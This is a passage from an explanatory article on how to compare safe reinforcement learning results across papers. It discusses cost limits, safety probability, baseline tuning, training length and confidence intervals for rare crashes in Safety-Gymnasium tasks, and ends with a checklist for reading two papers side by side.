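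Real results show similar differences. On PointGoal2, Wagner and colleagues' method, SB-TRPO, had an average cost of 18, and TRPO-Lagrangian had 17. But SB-TRPO finished 68% of episodes without an unsafe step, compared with 79% for TRPO-Lagrangian. TRPO-Lagrangian therefore had fewer unsafe episodes, but they contained more unsafe steps on average, about 81 compared with 56 for SB-TRPO. These averages are the average cost divided by the share of unsafe episodes.

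On CarCircle2, which of two baselines looks safer depends on the measure. TRPO-Lagrangian did better than PPO-Lagrangian on average cost (18 against 22) but worse on safety probability (81% against 86%). The results varied so much between runs that neither difference is reliable.

Methods with similar average costs can still differ in how often an episode exceeds the cost limit. Moghimi and Ávila Pires report average costs of 5.0 for UCP and 5.1 for the plain Lagrangian method on PointCircle2, where the limit was 25. UCP exceeded the limit in 0.2% of episodes and the plain method in 7.9%.

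Safe reward can be useful because it combines return and safety in one number. On PointGoal2, a baseline called CUP had three times SB-TRPO's return (7.2 against 2.4), but 85% of its episodes included an unsafe step. Its safe reward was 0.95, against 1.6 for SB-TRPO. The measure works badly when returns are negative, because an unsafe step then raises the episode's score to zero. On the same task, CPO averaged −1.5 by return and −1.3 by safe reward.

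### Equal costs from different obstacles

In Button, robots with similar total costs can differ widely in how often they touch gremlins. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained a version of UCP with separate budgets for wrong buttons, gremlins and hazards, and tested it on CarButton2:

| Budgets for buttons, gremlins and hazards | Return | Total cost | Cost from gremlins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 0, 0 | 2.3 | 9.4 | 2.2 |
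| 10, 10, 10 | 4.5 | 10.1 | 3.8 |
| 0, 25, 0 | 2.8 | 10.5 | 7.1 |

The totals are within about 12% of one another, but the cost from gremlins more than triples.

### What each method learned from

A method that is allowed to query a simulator can return to the same spot thousands of times and try every action, whereas a robot that learns only from its own steps may visit that spot once and see the result of only one action. Simulator access is a great advantage when crashes are rare. In Circuit, the threat function had this advantage, but CPO and the ordinary DQN did not.

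In Li and colleagues' experiment, the methods receive different information about the cost. PPO-Lagrangian receives the true cost at every step. Their own method never does, and instead receives 20,000 answers to questions about which of two runs was safer and whether each run was within the limit. A program with access to the true costs gives these answers in place of a person. RLSF, another baseline, learns from the same kind of feedback but also receives the true limit in advance.

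Their method almost matched PPO-Lagrangian in Goal, with a return of 23.4 against 23.5, which is impressive given how much less information it had. But 18,000 of the answers it used were collected in advance, about runs by a PPO-Lagrangian agent. That agent had learned from the true costs, and any accidents it had while learning are missing from the new method's training curve. The result supports learning a safety rule from feedback, but it is only weak evidence of how safely a robot could learn with no earlier data.

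Training length also varies. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained UCP for 3 million steps, and Wagner and colleagues trained their agents for 20 million. A robot that is unsafe on 2.5% of its steps would take 75,000 unsafe steps in the shorter training and 500,000 in the longer one. The cost rate would be the same in both cases, but the total would matter more for a real robot.

UCP can learn in fewer steps partly because, unlike PPO and TRPO, it reuses old experience. To compare such methods for safe exploration, researchers should report how many accidents each had before it reached a given return. They should give separate counts for simulated accidents and for accidents that happened while collecting any earlier data.

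### Weak baselines make new methods look better

A new method often comes with other improvements that its baselines lack. Moghimi and Ávila Pires took their baselines from OmniSafe, a library of safe-learning algorithms, and tuned them extensively, but UCP still had the advantage of two standard techniques unrelated to its new constraint. Its networks predict the whole range of possible future rewards and costs, while ordinary networks predict only the average. It also learns from several observed steps at a time before relying on a prediction.

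The plain Lagrangian method has these techniques too, so it shows how much they contribute. On CarGoal1, with a limit of 25, the results were:

| Method | Return | Cost | Episodes with a cost above 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian from OmniSafe | 14.8 | 22.6 | Not given |
| SAC-Lagrangian from OmniSafe | 15.4 | 31.7 | Not given |
| Plain Lagrangian with UCP's techniques | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29% |
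| UCP | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9% |

UCP builds on soft actor-critic (SAC). UCP's return is more than double that of the OmniSafe baselines, but plain SAC has an even higher return and still keeps its average cost below 25. The new constraint therefore doesn't explain UCP's advantage in return over the baselines, but it seems to explain why UCP exceeds a cost of 25 only a third as often as plain SAC.

The choice of budget can also put a baseline at a disadvantage. For the tasks with a speed limit, Moghimi and Ávila Pires reported UCP at whichever of four budgets worked best, but reported the baselines at a single budget of 25. On Walker2d, one of these tasks, UCP's return was 3,057, against 2,065 for PPOSauté, a method that also shows the agent its remaining budget. When they retrained PPOSauté with a budget of 5, its return rose to 3,023. They ran this check on all 22 tasks and found a clear improvement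 in only two, so the choice of budget cannot explain UCP's lead in general.

Wagner and colleagues set every baseline's cost limit to zero and otherwise used the default settings of SafePO, the library that Ji and colleagues released alongside Safety-Gymnasium. Ji and colleagues ran their own tests with a limit of 25, so the defaults may suit that limit better than zero. SB-TRPO doesn't use a cost limit, so it avoids this problem. Each of its updates must achieve at least 75% of the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region, and it uses the remaining freedom to improve the reward. The experiment is good evidence that standard algorithms with standard settings do badly at a limit of zero, but weaker evidence that they would still lose to SB-TRPO after careful tuning for that limit.

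Leaving out part of an algorithm, as Chow and colleagues did with CPO's line search, can also weaken a baseline.

Results sometimes agree across papers. In Push and Button, Moghimi and Ávila Pires found that their tuned baselines performed about as well as Ji and colleagues had reported three years earlier. Both groups used the same suite and limit. This agreement makes a copying error or a broken installation less likely, but the much higher returns of the plain Lagrangian method suggest that both groups' baselines performed well below what a Lagrangian method can achieve.

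### Few runs and rare crashes

Moghimi and Ávila Pires give the plain Lagrangian method's cost on PointCircle1 as 54.9 ± 1.6 in one table and 54.9 ± 79.9 in another. Both figures come from the same five training runs, each followed by 1,000 test episodes. The narrow range is about what you would get by treating the 5,000 episodes as independent. The wide range is a 95% confidence interval calculated from the averages of the five runs.

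The wide interval is the right one for judging the algorithm. The 1,000 episodes from one run all use the same policy, so they measure that policy very precisely but can't be used to predict the result of another run. An interval from −25 to 135 is too wide to tell whether the method usually keeps its cost below 25.

The symbol ± can also stand for different quantities. Wagner and colleagues use it for the standard deviation between runs, which describes how much single runs differ. A confidence interval describes how well the runs pin down the average. To get from one to the other, a reader multiplies the standard deviation by a factor that depends on the number of runs:

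| Training runs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 2 | ± 9.0 standard deviations |
| 3 | ± 2.5 |
| 5 | ± 1.2 |
| 10 | ± 0.7 |

SB-TRPO's cost of 18 ± 6 on PointGoal2 is a mean and standard deviation over five runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 18 ± 7. With two runs, the same standard deviation would give 18 ± 54. Both intervals are accurate only if the runs' average costs roughly follow a bell curve, which they may not.

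Li and colleagues point out that costs tend to have a heavy tail, meaning that a few episodes are far worse than the rest. A robot that has just hit something is often still in a dangerous place and soon hits something else. Tests with few episodes can miss these cases. The invented robot that gets stuck in one episode out of ten has an average cost of 20, but a ten-episode test has a 35% chance of including no episode where it gets stuck, which would give a measured cost of zero.

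The same problem affects crash rates of 0%. If the true crash rate is p, the chance of n episodes without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest crash rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect test:

| Test episodes, all without a crash | True crash rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% |

If a robot never crashes during testing, the 95% upper confidence bound on its crash rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of episodes. To show that a robot crashes less than once in 1,000 episodes, a researcher therefore needs about 3,000 episodes without a crash.

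Comparing two low crash rates is harder still. On Circuit's original track, the threat-function method crashed in 0% of test episodes and the best DQN in 5%. If each method drove 100 episodes and both were equally safe, all five crashes would come from the same method about 6% of the time, so the result would be suggestive but not conclusive.

More test episodes can't make up for too few training runs when only some runs produce a dangerous policy. If one run in ten does, there is a 59% chance that none of five runs will, so even excellent results from five runs can't rule out an occasional dangerous policy. A 95% chance of seeing at least one requires 29 runs, and hardly anyone trains that many.

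### Reading two papers side by side

A reader who wants to compare two papers can go through the following steps:

1. Check that the task is the same, including the suite, its version, the level, the episode length and the events that add to the cost. The various versions of Point Gather fail this check. If the tasks differ, only the ranking within each paper is usable.
2. Compare the cost limits and what they apply to. If the limits differ, look for a sweep that shows how much the limit matters on this task.
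3. Convert the measures where possible, using the table below.
4. Find a baseline that both papers tested at the same limit. If its scores roughly agree, the scores of the new methods are probably comparable too. If they don't, go back to the rankings within each paper.
5. Check what each method learned from, and whether its training curve includes all the accidents.
6. Check whether the difference is large compared with the variation between training runs.

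| Reported number | Converts to | What the reader needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per step | Cost per episode | The episode length, if it is always the same |
| Crash rate | Safety probability | That both count the same events |
| Average undiscounted cost | An upper bound on the crash rate | That every crash costs at least 1; the bound is useful only for averages below 1 |
| Return that includes a collision penalty | Return with a different penalty | The average number of collisions per episode |
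| Standard deviation between runs | Confidence interval | The number of runs |

Changing the collision penalty, as in the example from Jam, only rescores a finished policy.

Returns at different limits can't be converted into each other, because a robot with a different limit learns to behave differently. Scores relative to a reference agent, such as Safety Gym's normalised returns, can't be converted either if the reference agents differ. Such numbers are only useful for ranking methods within one paper. Some numbers can't be compared even indirectly, such as a crash rate with an average cost of 20, or the cost of a finished policy with the cost during training.

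UCP and SB-TRPO are a good test of the procedure because both papers include PointGoal2. With a budget of 15, UCP had a return of 7.6 and a cost of 7.5. SB-TRPO had a return of 2.4 and a cost of 18. Both results come from five runs in the same suite, and the gaps are larger than the confidence intervals. However, Wagner and colleagues averaged cost over the last 50 episodes of training, when the robot may still have been taking random exploratory actions, while Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested the finished policy. This difference could explain part of the gap in cost, but probably not a return three times as high.

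UCP therefore appears to have produced the better policy by return and average cost, but it is less clear why. Both papers include PPO-Lagrangian, but with limits of 25 and 0, so we can't use it to check whether the two set-ups are equivalent. UCP's more advanced networks may account for much of its lead, as they did on CarGoal1.

Readers also cannot tell which policy is more likely to finish an episode without an accident. SB-TRPO did so in 68% of episodes, but for UCP, Moghimi and Ávila Pires report how often the cost exceeded 25, not how often it was zero. The comparison cannot show which method would do less damage while learning either, because Wagner and colleagues assume that training happens in simulation and leave safe exploration aside.
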